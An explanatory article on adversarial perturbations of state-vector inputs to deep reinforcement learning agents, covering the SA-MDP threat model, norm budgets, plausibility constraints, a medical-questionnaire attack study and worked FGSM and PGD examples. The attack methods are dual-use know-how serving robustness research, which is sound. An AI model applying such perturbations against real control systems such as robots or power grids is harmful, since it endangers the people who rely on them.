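# Adversarial perturbations of state-vector inputs to deep reinforcement learning agents

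## What is attacked when an agent reads a state vector?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The network receives a description of its situation and outputs an action, which earns a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the network towards the actions that earned more. Some agents trained this way receive images, such as the screen of a video game. Many others, including many simulated robots, receive a state vector, which is a short list of numbers such as joint angles, speeds, and the height of the body above the ground.

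An adversarial perturbation of a state vector is a small error deliberately added to its numbers to make the agent act badly. The idea came from image recognition, and the early targets in reinforcement learning also read images. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, credit Huang and colleagues (2017) with the first systematic demonstration, which used Atari games. Agents that read state vectors raise separate questions because their inputs are few and come in different units, and a false value usually has a physical meaning, such as the wrong position for a robot's knee.

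### States, actions and rewards in CartPole

CartPole is the smallest of the standard test tasks. A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source task library Gymnasium, lists four inputs: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* gives an example of a typical starting reading, about (0.012, −0.010, 0.023, 0.015). At each time step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tilts by more than 12°, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

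In CartPole, the state *s* is the true situation of cart and pole at one moment. The policy π is the function, here a neural network, that turns the reading into an action *a* or into a probability for each action. The return is the total reward over an episode, so an agent that never drops the pole has a return of 500 and one that drops it at step 40 has a return of 40. The reading and the state are the same four numbers unless an attack on the observations changes the reading, and most introductions to the subject use one word for both.

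Researchers call the agent under attack the victim, and four training algorithms recur among victims. DQN (deep Q-network) learns a critic *Q(s,a)*, which estimates the future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*, and picks the action with the highest estimate from a finite list of discrete actions. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a critic and uses it to train a network that outputs one exact continuous action, such as a set of motor torques. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns a probability distribution over discrete or continuous actions, along with a simpler critic *V(s)* that estimates future reward from the state alone. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a distribution over continuous actions, usually with a *Q* critic, and its objective includes a bonus for varied actions.

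The effect of a false reading depends on whether the agent's actions are discrete or continuous. A DQN agent acts differently only if the false reading changes which action has the highest Q-value. When an agent outputs torques, almost any false reading changes them, but the change may be too small to matter.

### How long the list is

State vectors vary widely in size, and CartPole's, with four numbers, is at the small end. The sizes below recur in work on attacks, with the usual Atari input for comparison.

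| Task | Inputs | What they describe | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | cart position and speed, pole angle and angular speed | discrete |
| LunarLander | 8 | the lander's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and a contact flag for each leg | discrete or continuous |
| Hopper | 11 | height, joint angles and velocities of a one-legged robot | continuous |
| Walker2d | 17 | the same kinds of quantity for a two-legged robot | continuous |
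| highway-v0 | 25 | kinematic features of a driving scene | discrete or continuous |
| Ant | 111 | positions, velocities and contact forces of a four-legged robot | continuous |
| Humanoid | 376 | positions, velocities, inertias and forces of a human-shaped robot | continuous |
| Atari game | 28,224 | pixel values | discrete |

The figure for highway-v0 comes from the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues. The Atari figure counts the 84 × 84 pixels in each of the four successive frames that an agent usually receives together. Even Humanoid's state vector is 75 times shorter than the Atari input.

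Some inputs in a state vector are not continuous measurements. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* describes two of LunarLander's eight inputs as true-or-false values that show whether each leg is touching the ground. A sensor error of 0.05, which makes sense for a height, is meaningless for these values. Hopper's inputs, according to Gymnasium, are in a mix of metres, radians and metres per second.

All these agents are usually called "low-dimensional", but the term has no fixed limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, count Walker2d, with its 17 inputs, among the tasks with a relatively high-dimensional state. That is true compared with CartPole, but even Humanoid has far fewer inputs than a screen of pixels.

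The longer state vectors can differ in size between versions of the same task. Older versions of Humanoid supply 376 inputs, but the current one supplies 348 because the maintainers removed entries that were always zero, according to Gymnasium's *Humanoid*. Of the 348, 45 are positions and velocities, and the rest are inertias, forces and further velocities that the simulator computes along the way. Ant went from 111 inputs to 105 for the same reason, in the version that Gymnasium's *Ant* describes. According to the same page, older versions of Ant reported every contact force as zero when run with certain releases of the physics software.

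Contact forces make up most of Ant's inputs. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a library that reimplements these tasks, lists 27 inputs for Ant without them and 111 for the older version with them. In an affected set-up, only 27 of an Ant agent's 111 inputs ever changed, but an attacker allowed to alter any input could also alter the other 84. If a study reports results for "Ant" without giving the version, readers can't tell how many working inputs its agent had.

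### The attacker between the sensor and the policy

In image recognition, an adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a trained network give a wrong output, though the right answer is still the same. The definition needs more care for an agent, because there may be no single right action and each action affects the states the agent faces later. Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), a formal definition that much later work adopts.

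Zhang and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *R(s,a,s′)* for going from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*, a probability *p(s′|s,a)* for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To this they add an adversary ν, a function that takes the true state *s* and returns the false state ν(*s*) that the agent will read. They also add a perturbation set *B(s)*, which holds every reading the adversary may show when the true state is *s*. Without such a limit the problem becomes trivial, because an adversary that may show anything can leave the agent with no usable information. In practice *B(s)* contains states close to *s*, but closeness is hard to measure when one entry of the vector is an angle and another is a speed.

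At each step of an attack, the environment is in state *s*, and the adversary picks ν(*s*) from *B(s)*. The policy receives ν(*s*) and outputs an action. The environment applies that action to the true state *s*, returns the reward, and moves to the next true state.

If the pole in CartPole leans one degree to the right, the agent should push right to bring the cart back under it. If an attacker reports a lean of one degree to the left instead, the policy pushes left. The attacker changed only the reported angle, but the agent's own push makes the pole lean further right at the next step. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a car that plans a sensible route from a faulty position reading and drives into a wall.

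For a fixed policy π and a fixed adversary ν, the expected discounted reward from state *s* onwards is

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\Big|\;s_t=s\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Written as a relation between one step and the next, it becomes

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\right].$$

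The adversary appears only inside the policy, while the probabilities and rewards depend on the true *s*. Researchers usually report the same quantity without the discount, summing the rewards over each episode and averaging over many episodes. This is the return under attack, which they compare with the natural return that the same agent earns without an adversary.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed π and a fixed ν together amount to a single policy, which in state *s* takes the action π would take in ν(*s*). An attack on observations can therefore do no more harm than a bad policy could do with the same motors. At each step, the attacker can only induce actions that the victim would choose for some state in *B(s)*. If the policy outputs much the same action throughout *B(s)*, the attacker can do little to change the victim's behavior.

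Ordinary sensor noise also makes the reading differ from the true state. An older model, the partially observable Markov decision process, describes this noise with fixed probabilities for each reading given the state. Zhang and colleagues hold that this model cannot express a worst case. The distinction is small when ν is fixed, since ν is then simply a sensor that errs in a consistent way, but it matters when the attacker can study π first and choose ν to exploit it.

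### From 100 to nothing in three states

A toy example from the same paper shows how far the value can fall under attack. It has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. Without an attacker, the best policy is to move on from state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3. This earns 1 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state.

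Now suppose an adversary shows the agent state 2 whenever the true state is 1, and state 1 whenever the true state is 2 or 3.

| True state | State the agent reads | Action | Reward | Next true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | stay | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | move on | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | move on | 0 | 1 |

Wherever the agent starts, it ends up in state 1 and stays there, taking the action that would be right in state 2. It earns no reward at any step, so its value is 0. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because its actions do not depend on the state it observes.

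The adversary in this example can show the agent any state in place of the true one, so *B(s)* is the whole state space and the perturbation can be as large as the task allows. The example shows that a policy's value without an attacker guarantees nothing about its value under attack. Experiments are needed to determine whether *small* errors can do comparable harm to agents with four, 17 or 376 inputs.

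### Neighbouring threats

Several other kinds of attack go by similar names, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

An attacker may change the physical state itself, so that the agent accurately reads a state the attacker has altered. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) study this in a simulated kitchen, where the attacker acts only before the episode begins, putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot.

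A change to the dynamics alters how the world responds to an action, for instance by making a robot's leg heavier or longer than it was in training. The agent's readings remain accurate. In the formulas above, the change would modify *p*, and ν would not appear.

In an attack on the actions, the policy receives the true state and outputs a good action, but the attacker changes that action before it reaches the motor.

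An attacker can poison the training data before the agent is deployed. This changes the policy that training produces, so the agent may act badly even when its readings are accurate.

What an attack changes matters when comparing defences. Wang and Liu argue that existing methods for robust agents, most of which were designed for false observations, are poorly suited to changes in the environment itself.

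### What the attacker may do and know

Most experiments make assumptions that favour the attacker. The victim's weights are fixed after training, so it cannot learn from the attack, and it cannot notice that its returns have dropped. Zhang and colleagues build this into their analysis by assuming that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time, so the same true state always produces the same false reading. They leave attackers that remember earlier steps, or that change their method midway, to later work.

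The attacker also acts at every step, with a new perturbation for each observation. Zhang and colleagues describe an exception, work by Lin and colleagues in which the adversary attacks at only some time steps. The attacker knows the true state *s*, because it has to choose an observation near *s*. In the software of Mohan and colleagues, the attack is a module between the environment and the trained policy. It takes in the clean observation and passes an altered one to the policy.

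Altering the state vector takes a few lines of code in a simulator. On a physical machine, the attacker has to intercept the data in real time for as long as the attack lasts. Wang and Liu cite this need for real-time access as a reason to study other threats.

Attacks vary more in what the attacker knows about the victim. A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and so compute gradients, which show how to nudge each input to change the output most. A black-box attacker, who can't read the weights, may add random noise, experiment with the victim and observe the results, or craft perturbations on a substitute network in the hope that they also work on the real one. Behzadan and Munir tried this last approach on DQN agents. Mohan and colleagues ran three attacks that all need gradients from the policy, and they list black-box attacks as future work.

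White-box attacks also differ in how much access they need. Several need the critic as well as the policy, to identify actions that lead to low return. But an agent trained with DDPG or PPO uses its critic only during training, so somebody who copies the deployed network may not get one. PPO's critic would not be enough anyway, because it estimates the value of states, not of individual actions. Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the attacker observe the trained agent and train a new critic from its behavior. Their attacker still needs the policy's weights, but nothing else from training.

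## How is a small change to a state vector defined?

Any claim about "small" errors depends on what the perturbation set *B(s)* contains. Zhang and colleagues give the possible readings of a sensor with limited accuracy as an example, but their experiments, like most others, use a simpler rule. The researchers choose a distance measure and a number ε, called the budget. The attacker may then show the agent any reading whose distance from the true one is at most ε.

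### Four measures of a change

Let *s* be the true reading and *ŝ* the false one. The change δ = *ŝ* − *s* has one entry for each input. Four measures of its size are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_0=\text{number of entries with }\delta_i\neq 0.$$

If an attacker changes CartPole's four inputs by (0.01, −0.02, 0.03, 0), the ℓ∞ size of the change is its largest absolute value, 0.03. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, about 0.037. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute values, 0.06, and the ℓ0 size is 3 because three inputs changed. ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves its ℓ0 size the same.

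Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker may change every input by up to ε at once, as if all the sensors on a robot were slightly out of calibration. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit restricts the combined change across all inputs. Changing one input by 0.05 has size 0.05 under either measure. Changing four inputs by 0.025 each also has size 0.05 in ℓ2, but it has size 0.1 in ℓ1, so an ℓ1 limit favours attacks that concentrate on a few inputs.

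An ℓ0 limit restricts how many inputs can change, so it can model one or two sensors that have failed completely or that someone has taken over. It does not restrict how far those inputs may move, so it needs a second limit, such as the range of values the sensor can output. Mohan and colleagues' benchmark software includes an attack of roughly this kind, which changes the two most influential inputs at each iteration.

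For any change, the ℓ∞ size is no larger than the ℓ2 size, which is no larger than the ℓ1 size. For the same ε, an attacker therefore has the most freedom under an ℓ∞ limit, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs.

### Why "invisible" does not work for numbers

By an informal standard, a change to an image is small if a person would not notice it. When Zhang and colleagues attacked agents that play Atari games, they put pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and set ε to 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

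A state vector has no such standard. Anyone who compares two logs can see every change, such as a pole angle of 0.023 instead of 0.021, but cannot tell by looking which value is true. Even a large change may look normal.

One substitute is to limit each change to the accuracy of the sensor. If a joint sensor is accurate to 0.1°, an attacker who changes its reading by at most 0.1° causes only errors that the sensor could have made by itself. This gives each input its own limit in its own unit, but it requires a real sensor with a data sheet. Simulated robots have no such sensors, and some of their inputs are internal forces that no real robot would measure directly.

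Another substitute is plausibility, meaning that an operator or an automatic check would accept the false reading given the rest of the vector. Plausibility can allow far larger errors than sensor accuracy does. For example, a position reading that is wrong by a whole street can still be an ordinary position for a delivery robot.

In simulation, researchers mostly define a small change by reusing a number from earlier papers. This is good enough for comparing two defences, but it does not show whether a real fault or attacker could produce a change of that size.

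### The smallest change that flips one decision

An invented policy for CartPole shows how the choice of measure affects the answer. The policy computes a score *g(s)* = *w*·*s*, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It pushes the cart right if the score is above zero and left otherwise. The inputs are normalised, so each one counts standard deviations from its usual value. The weights and the current reading are

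$$w=(0.2,\ 0.5,\ 3.0,\ 1.5),\qquad s=(0.1,\ -0.2,\ 0.05,\ 0.1),$$

in the order cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and angular velocity. The score is 0.02 − 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.22, so the policy pushes right. After a change δ the score becomes 0.22 + *w*·δ. To make the policy push left, the attacker has to find a δ that lowers the score by 0.22, and wants the smallest one.

Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change each input by up to ε, independently of the others. All four weights are positive, so the attacker lowers each input by the full ε, and the score falls by (0.2 + 0.5 + 3.0 + 1.5)ε = 5.2ε. A fall of 0.22 needs ε = 0.22/5.2 ≈ 0.042. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, give the general form for a linear model: the most effective ℓ∞ change is ε·sign(*w*), which moves every input by the same amount, in the direction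 given by the sign of its weight.

Under ℓ1, each unit of total change lowers the score by the weight of the input the attacker changes. The attacker therefore does best to change only the pole angle, which has the largest weight. The required change is 0.22/3.0 ≈ 0.073.

Under ℓ2, the best change points exactly opposite to *w*. The score then falls by ε times the Euclidean length of *w*, which is √11.54 ≈ 3.40, so the attacker needs ε ≈ 0.22/3.40 ≈ 0.065.

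All three answers follow one formula:

$$\min\|\delta\|=\frac{|g(s)|}{\|w\|_*},\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta .$$

The dual norm of the weights, ‖*w*‖\*, is the largest change in the score that an attacker can cause with a perturbation budget of 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

We can convert these results into physical units by assuming standard deviations of 0.5 m for the cart's position, 0.5 m/s for its velocity, 0.05 rad for the pole's angle and 0.5 rad/s for its angular velocity. Each input falls by the amount shown.

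| Measure | Smallest size | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.042 | 2.1 cm | 2.1 cm/s | 0.12° | 1.2°/s |
| ℓ2 | 0.065 | 0.2 cm | 0.5 cm/s | 0.16° | 0.8°/s |
| ℓ1 | 0.073 | 0 | 0 | 0.21° | 0 |

If the usual pole angle is zero, the pole actually leans 0.14° to the right. The ℓ1 attack changes the reading to 0.07° to the left. The ℓ∞ attack leaves the reading slightly to the right, but the small errors in all four inputs together flip the decision. Under ℓ0, which counts the inputs changed, one is enough. Any of the four would work if changed far enough, but the cart's position would have to be wrong by 55 cm.

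These changes are tiny compared with the 12° at which the episode ends, but the example starts close to the decision boundary. If the pole leaned 5° to the right and the other inputs stayed the same, the score would be about 5.3. The smallest ℓ∞ change needed to flip the decision would then be about 1.02, or 24 times as large as in the example. Under this rule, decisions are easiest to flip when the pole is almost balanced and a single wrong push does little harm.

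In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) call this distance the robust radius of a policy at a state. They define it as the radius of the largest ℓ∞ ball around *s* in which the policy's decision stays the same. In the example it is 0.042. If the radius is larger than ε at every state, an attacker with budget ε can never change an action or lower the return. The radius is easy to calculate for a linear rule because the boundary is flat. Nie and colleagues note that calculating it for an ordinary deep network takes a great deal of computation.

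The definition suits only discrete actions. For an agent that outputs continuous actions, such as motor torques, researchers instead ask how much the output can change within the perturbation budget.

### One budget, three meanings

Normalising a state vector replaces each input *sᵢ* with (*sᵢ* − μᵢ)/σᵢ, where μᵢ is the input's mean and σᵢ its standard deviation. The mean cancels out in the difference between two readings, so a normalised change of ε is a physical change of εσᵢ, whatever the input's unit. In the CartPole example, a normalised budget of 0.05 equals 2.5 cm of cart position and 0.14° of pole angle.

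If the attacker instead has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on the raw readings, the cart's position can move by 5 cm, a tenth of a standard deviation, and the pole's angle can move by 0.05 rad (2.9°), a whole standard deviation. The attacker can then lower the score by 0.02 + 0.05 + 3.00 + 0.15 = 3.22, about twelve times the 5.2 × 0.05 = 0.26 possible with the normalised budget. Nearly all the difference comes from the pole angle. If the simulator had reported angles in degrees, a raw budget of 0.05 would have meant 0.05°, and the attacker would have been much weaker.

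A third convention scales each input so that its full range runs from 0 to 1. A CartPole episode continues only while the cart's position stays within a 4.8 m range and the pole's angle within a 24° range. If those ranges are used for scaling, a budget of 0.05 corresponds to 24 cm in position and 1.2° in angle. The two velocities have no such limits, so the experimenter has to choose their ranges.

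| Scale of the state | Cart position, budget 0.05 | Pole angle, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 2.5 cm | 0.14° |
| Full range from 0 to 1 | 24 cm | 1.2° |
| Raw metres and radians | 5 cm | 2.9° |

One drawback of standard deviations is that they depend on how the agent behaves. A skilled CartPole agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so its pole angle has a smaller standard deviation than that of a clumsy agent, which lets the pole swing. The same normalised budget therefore lets an attacker change the clumsy agent's angle reading by more degrees. A comparison between two agents is fair only if both use the same scale. Zhang and colleagues addressed this for their DDPG agents. According to their appendix on training, they calculated the standard deviations from data collected with the ordinary DDPG policy, without an attacker.

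### Budgets in published experiments

Pattanaik and colleagues limited the ℓ2 size of the change and scaled the state space to run from 0 to 1. When they used attacks to train more robust agents, they set the size at 0.03 for Hopper and 0.05 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. As printed, however, the gradient attack moves the state by a random fraction of a step of length 1, without using ε, so the attacker could move an input across its whole range. The software presumably multiplied the step by ε, but a reader can't confirm this from the printed algorithm.

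Zhang and colleagues used ℓ∞ on normalised states, with a budget for each task. Mohan and colleagues used ℓ∞ for agents with discrete actions and ℓ2 for agents with continuous actions.

| Study | Measure | Scale | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattanaik and colleagues | ℓ2 | range from 0 to 1 | Hopper 0.03, HalfCheetah 0.05 (in training) |
| Zhang and colleagues, PPO agents | ℓ∞ | normalised | Walker2d 0.05, Hopper 0.075, Humanoid 0.075 |
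| Zhang and colleagues, DDPG agents | ℓ∞ | standard deviations | Walker2d 0.05, Hopper 0.075, Ant 0.2, InvertedPendulum 0.3, Reacher 1.5 |
| Mohan and colleagues | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | scaling to [−1, 1] offered as a defence | 0.005, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 |

Two results in this table with the same ε may involve quite different limits on the attacker. In the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can change each of the eight inputs of a discrete-action LunarLander agent by 0.05, for a total ℓ2 change of about 0.14. The attacker of a continuous-action agent is limited to an ℓ2 change of 0.05, about a third as much. If the continuous-action agent loses less of its return, the smaller limit could fully explain the difference.

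The budget printed in a paper can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report identical Hopper returns for their PPO agents in two tables, but one table gives the budget as 0.075 and the other as 0.05, so one of these values must be a mistake.

The budgets of 0.05 and 0.075 are small relative to each input's ordinary variation, but not necessarily relative to a sensor's typical error. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 20°, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 1°, which is a large error for a good joint sensor.

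In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, the attacker may shift every input by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which is hard to call small in any sense. If an input follows a bell curve, about 87% of its values lie within that distance of the mean. The attacker can therefore report the average on most steps and hide the true value. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each input separately, so the attacker can do this to several inputs at once. In the invented CartPole example, a budget of 1.5 would allow shifts of 75 cm and 4.3° and lower the score by 7.8, when a drop of 0.22 is enough.

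A budget this large can still serve as a stress test, and Zhang and colleagues use it to compare ordinary and robustly trained agents under the same conditions. But a drop in return on Reacher at a budget of 1.5 is weak evidence that small errors harm an agent's performance.

Nie and colleagues tested agents on CartPole, LunarLander and two other classic tasks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.2, in steps of 0.02. A curve of return against budget lets readers see where performance breaks down, whatever size of change they consider small. But they also need to know whether the budget applies to raw or normalised readings. In CartPole, a budget of 0.2 would be 11.5° of pole angle on raw readings, which is almost enough to end the episode, but only a fifth of a standard deviation on normalised ones.

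### Readings that no sensor could produce

The set of all readings within ε of the true one contains every nearby list of numbers, including many that could never occur.

The simplest gradient attack moves every input that affects the loss by ε. With a budget of 0.05, it changes a LunarLander contact flag from 0 to 0.05 or −0.05, which are impossible values because the flag is always 0 or 1. The attack cannot change the flag from 0 to 1 with this budget, and normalising the inputs does not make that possible. If a leg touches the ground on 5% of steps, its flag has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so changing it from 0 to 1 is a move of 4.6 standard deviations, which is more than any budget in the table allows.

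Angles cause a different problem, because a perturbed input may not match any angle. The angle of a joint that turns all the way round jumps from 359° to 0°, so simulators often report its cosine and sine instead. Acrobot, a swinging arm with two links, does this for both of its joints. Each pair of values must lie on the circle cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. When θ is zero, the true pair is (1, 0). An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows the attacker to show (0.9, 0.1), but no angle has that cosine and sine. The only valid pairs within the budget belong to angles between about −5.7° and 5.7°.

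The easiest restriction to impose is to keep each input within its valid range, and some attacks already do this. The algorithms Zhang and colleagues published for continuous control clip any value that falls outside its valid range.

Keeping the inputs consistent with each other is harder. Many of Humanoid's inputs, such as its inertias, depend on the robot's pose and movement. An attacker who is allowed to change any entry can report a bent knee with the inertias of a straight one. The inputs should also be consistent with earlier readings, since a reported position should agree with the speed reported a moment before.

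Some inputs never change, such as the contact forces in some older set-ups of Ant, which are always zero. A weight that multiplies an input of zero has no effect on the output, so ordinary gradient training leaves it at its random starting value. If an attacker makes such an input non-zero, the signal passes through untrained weights and the agent's response is arbitrary.

How much this matters depends on where the attacker interferes. An attacker who rewrites the data between the sensor and the policy can send any numbers, including impossible ones, though a simple check might catch those. An attacker who interferes with the sensor itself can produce only values the sensor is able to output, so an experiment that allows every nearby list of numbers may overstate the danger from this attacker. A proof that no such list changes the agent's action still holds, because it covers the valid readings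 as well as the impossible ones.

### Limits that fit the task

The simplest improvement is to give each input its own budget *bᵢ*, so that |δᵢ| ≤ *bᵢ*. An ℓ∞ budget of ε on normalised states is the special case *bᵢ* = εσᵢ. A contact flag can have a budget of zero, and a measured quantity can have a budget equal to the accuracy of its sensor.

Suppose the sensors in the CartPole example are accurate to 5 mm, 0.02 m/s, 0.002 rad and 0.02 rad/s. In physical units the policy's weights are 0.4, 1.0, 60 and 3.0. The attacker can lower the score by at most 0.002 + 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.202, which is less than 0.22, so the policy keeps pushing right. With an angle sensor accurate only to 0.0025 rad, the total would be 0.232 and the attacker would succeed. An engineer can use this calculation to decide which sensor to improve.

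Separate budgets still treat the inputs as unrelated. A covariance-weighted distance, also known as the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account which inputs usually move together:

$$d(s,\hat s)=\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how each pair varies together. If the inputs are uncorrelated, *d* is the ℓ2 size on the normalised state. If two normalised inputs have a correlation of 0.9, raising both by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.10. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 0.45, because that combination is rare.

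For a linear rule, the smallest change is now |*g*| divided by √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*). In the CartPole example, the best ℓ2 attack lowered both the pole's angle and its angular velocity. A correlation of 0.8 between those two inputs would make that change look normal and reduce the required distance from 0.065 to 0.051, while a correlation of −0.8 would increase the distance to 0.106.

This distance suits an attacker who wants false readings to look ordinary. It models a broken sensor poorly, because a sensor that fails while its neighbours stay accurate produces the combinations of readings that the formula treats as far away. A covariance matrix also cannot express that a contact flag has only two values or that an angle is circular.

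Explicit constraints can express both. Researchers write down the rules that a valid reading obeys, and the attacker must follow them and stay within the budget. Liu (2025), in the preprint *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, did this for an agent that questions patients. A DQN chooses which question to ask next, and a second network then predicts whether the patient is at high risk of dying within four years. The state consists of 50 answers and 50 flags that mark which questions the agent has asked. The attacks change only the answers.

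Liu wrote 247 medical rules. Some set bounds on a value, such as a limit on systolic blood pressure that rises with age. Others are conditional, such as the rule that a pregnant patient must be female and between 15 and 50 years old. After an attack alters a record, a solver moves each answer that breaks a rule back to a permitted value. If that fails, the solver looks for the closest record that satisfies every rule.

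Liu tried six attacks at seven budgets each, testing every combination on 1,000 patients whom the agent had originally classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the final prediction. Averaged over the budgets, the success rate ranged from 33% for the one-step gradient attack to 65% for AutoAttack, which combines four methods.

Those averages depend heavily on the budgets. Liu scaled the answers to between −1 and 1 and varied ε from 0.1 to 2.0. At 2.0 an attacker can replace any answer with any other, subject only to the medical rules. Liu concedes that the largest changes, such as changing an age from 20 to 60, would be easy to spot. Liu describes the range from 0.1 to 0.3 as minor measurement error or natural variation, but even this allows more than that for some answers. If age runs from 18 to 85, an ε of 0.3 allows a change of about ten years. Success rose steadily with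 the budget, so the lowest success rates in the study, 18% for the one-step attack and 37% for AutoAttack, are a better guide to small changes than the averages.

The abstract also claims a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible records. This is the share of configurations that passed the first check on bounds (41 of 42), not the share of altered records. In the same results, 35 configurations preserved the expected correlations, and 40 complied fully after the solver repaired them.

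Some of the rules reject accurate records of real patients. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, though many real patients exceed that. Another requires every patient with chronic obstructive lung disease to have smoked or to have had harmful exposure at work, but people with neither history also develop the disease. The rules on correlation can't be used to check a single altered record, because a correlation is a property of many records.

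Liu's patient records are tabular data, with one row per person and one column per answer. Attacking any classifier of such data, such as one that scores loan applications, is difficult for the same reasons as attacking a robot's state vector: the columns have different units, some hold categories, and some depend on others. Liu's comparison with the lower success rates, 15% to 25%, that Finlayson and colleagues reported on medical images does not support Liu's suggestion that models of tabular medical data are more vulnerable than models of medical images. The image attacks were meant to be imperceptible, whereas Liu's averages include budgets that span the entire range of an answer.

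Constraints for a robot are easier to defend than these medical rules, because a rule about blood pressure or lung disease has exceptions among real patients. The cosine and sine of an angle always give a point on the unit circle, and a contact flag is always 0 or 1.

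## How is one misleading state vector computed?

At each time step, the attacker has to pick one false reading *ŝ* from the perturbation set *B(s)*. Researchers treat this as a search. They write down an objective *J*, a function that is larger for readings that serve the attack better, and look for

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{x\in B(s)}J(x).$$

An attack therefore combines an objective with a search method. For a neural network there is usually no formula for the best reading, so most attacks start at the true state and follow the gradient of *J*.

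### One step along the gradient

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from image classification. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to reinforcement learning. They start from the rule for linear models given in the previous section, ε·sign(*w*). A deep network is not linear, but close to any one input it behaves roughly as if it were. FGSM therefore puts the gradient of the objective in place of the weights:

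$$\hat s=s+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big).$$

The attacker feeds the true state to the network, computes *J*, and backpropagates to find the derivative of *J* with respect to each input. The attacker then adds ε to each input whose derivative is positive and subtracts ε from each input whose derivative is negative, whatever the derivative's size.

The invented CartPole rule from the previous section has weights (0.2, 0.5, 3.0, 1.5). The normalised reading is (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, 0.1), and the score of 0.22 makes the policy push right. An attacker who wants a push to the left sets *J* to minus the score, so the gradient of *J* is (−0.2, −0.5, −3.0, −1.5). All four signs are negative, so with ε = 0.05 the attack subtracts 0.05 from each input, and the false reading is (0.05, −0.25, 0, 0.05). Its score is 0.01 − 0.125 + 0 + 0.075 = −0.04, and the policy pushes left. The pole's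 angle accounts for 0.15 of the 0.26 drop, although it changed by the same amount as the other inputs.

Huang and colleagues also give versions of FGSM for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, with budgets of ε√*d* and ε*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. In the CartPole example, these budgets are 0.1 and 0.2, and the attacks lower the score by 0.34 and 0.60. Under this convention, the ℓ1 attacker is the strongest at a given ε, whereas the ℓ∞ attacker is the strongest when all budgets are equal.

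### Several smaller steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(0)}=s,\qquad x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big[x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x^{(k)})\big)\Big].$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any vector outside *B(s)* to the nearest point in it. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each input to within ε of its true value. Some versions start at a random point in *B(s)* instead of at *s*.

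*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes FGSM and PGD attacks on an agent that controls voltages in a power grid. The attacks change only the voltage magnitudes in the state vector, which is easy to do by setting the change to zero for every other input.

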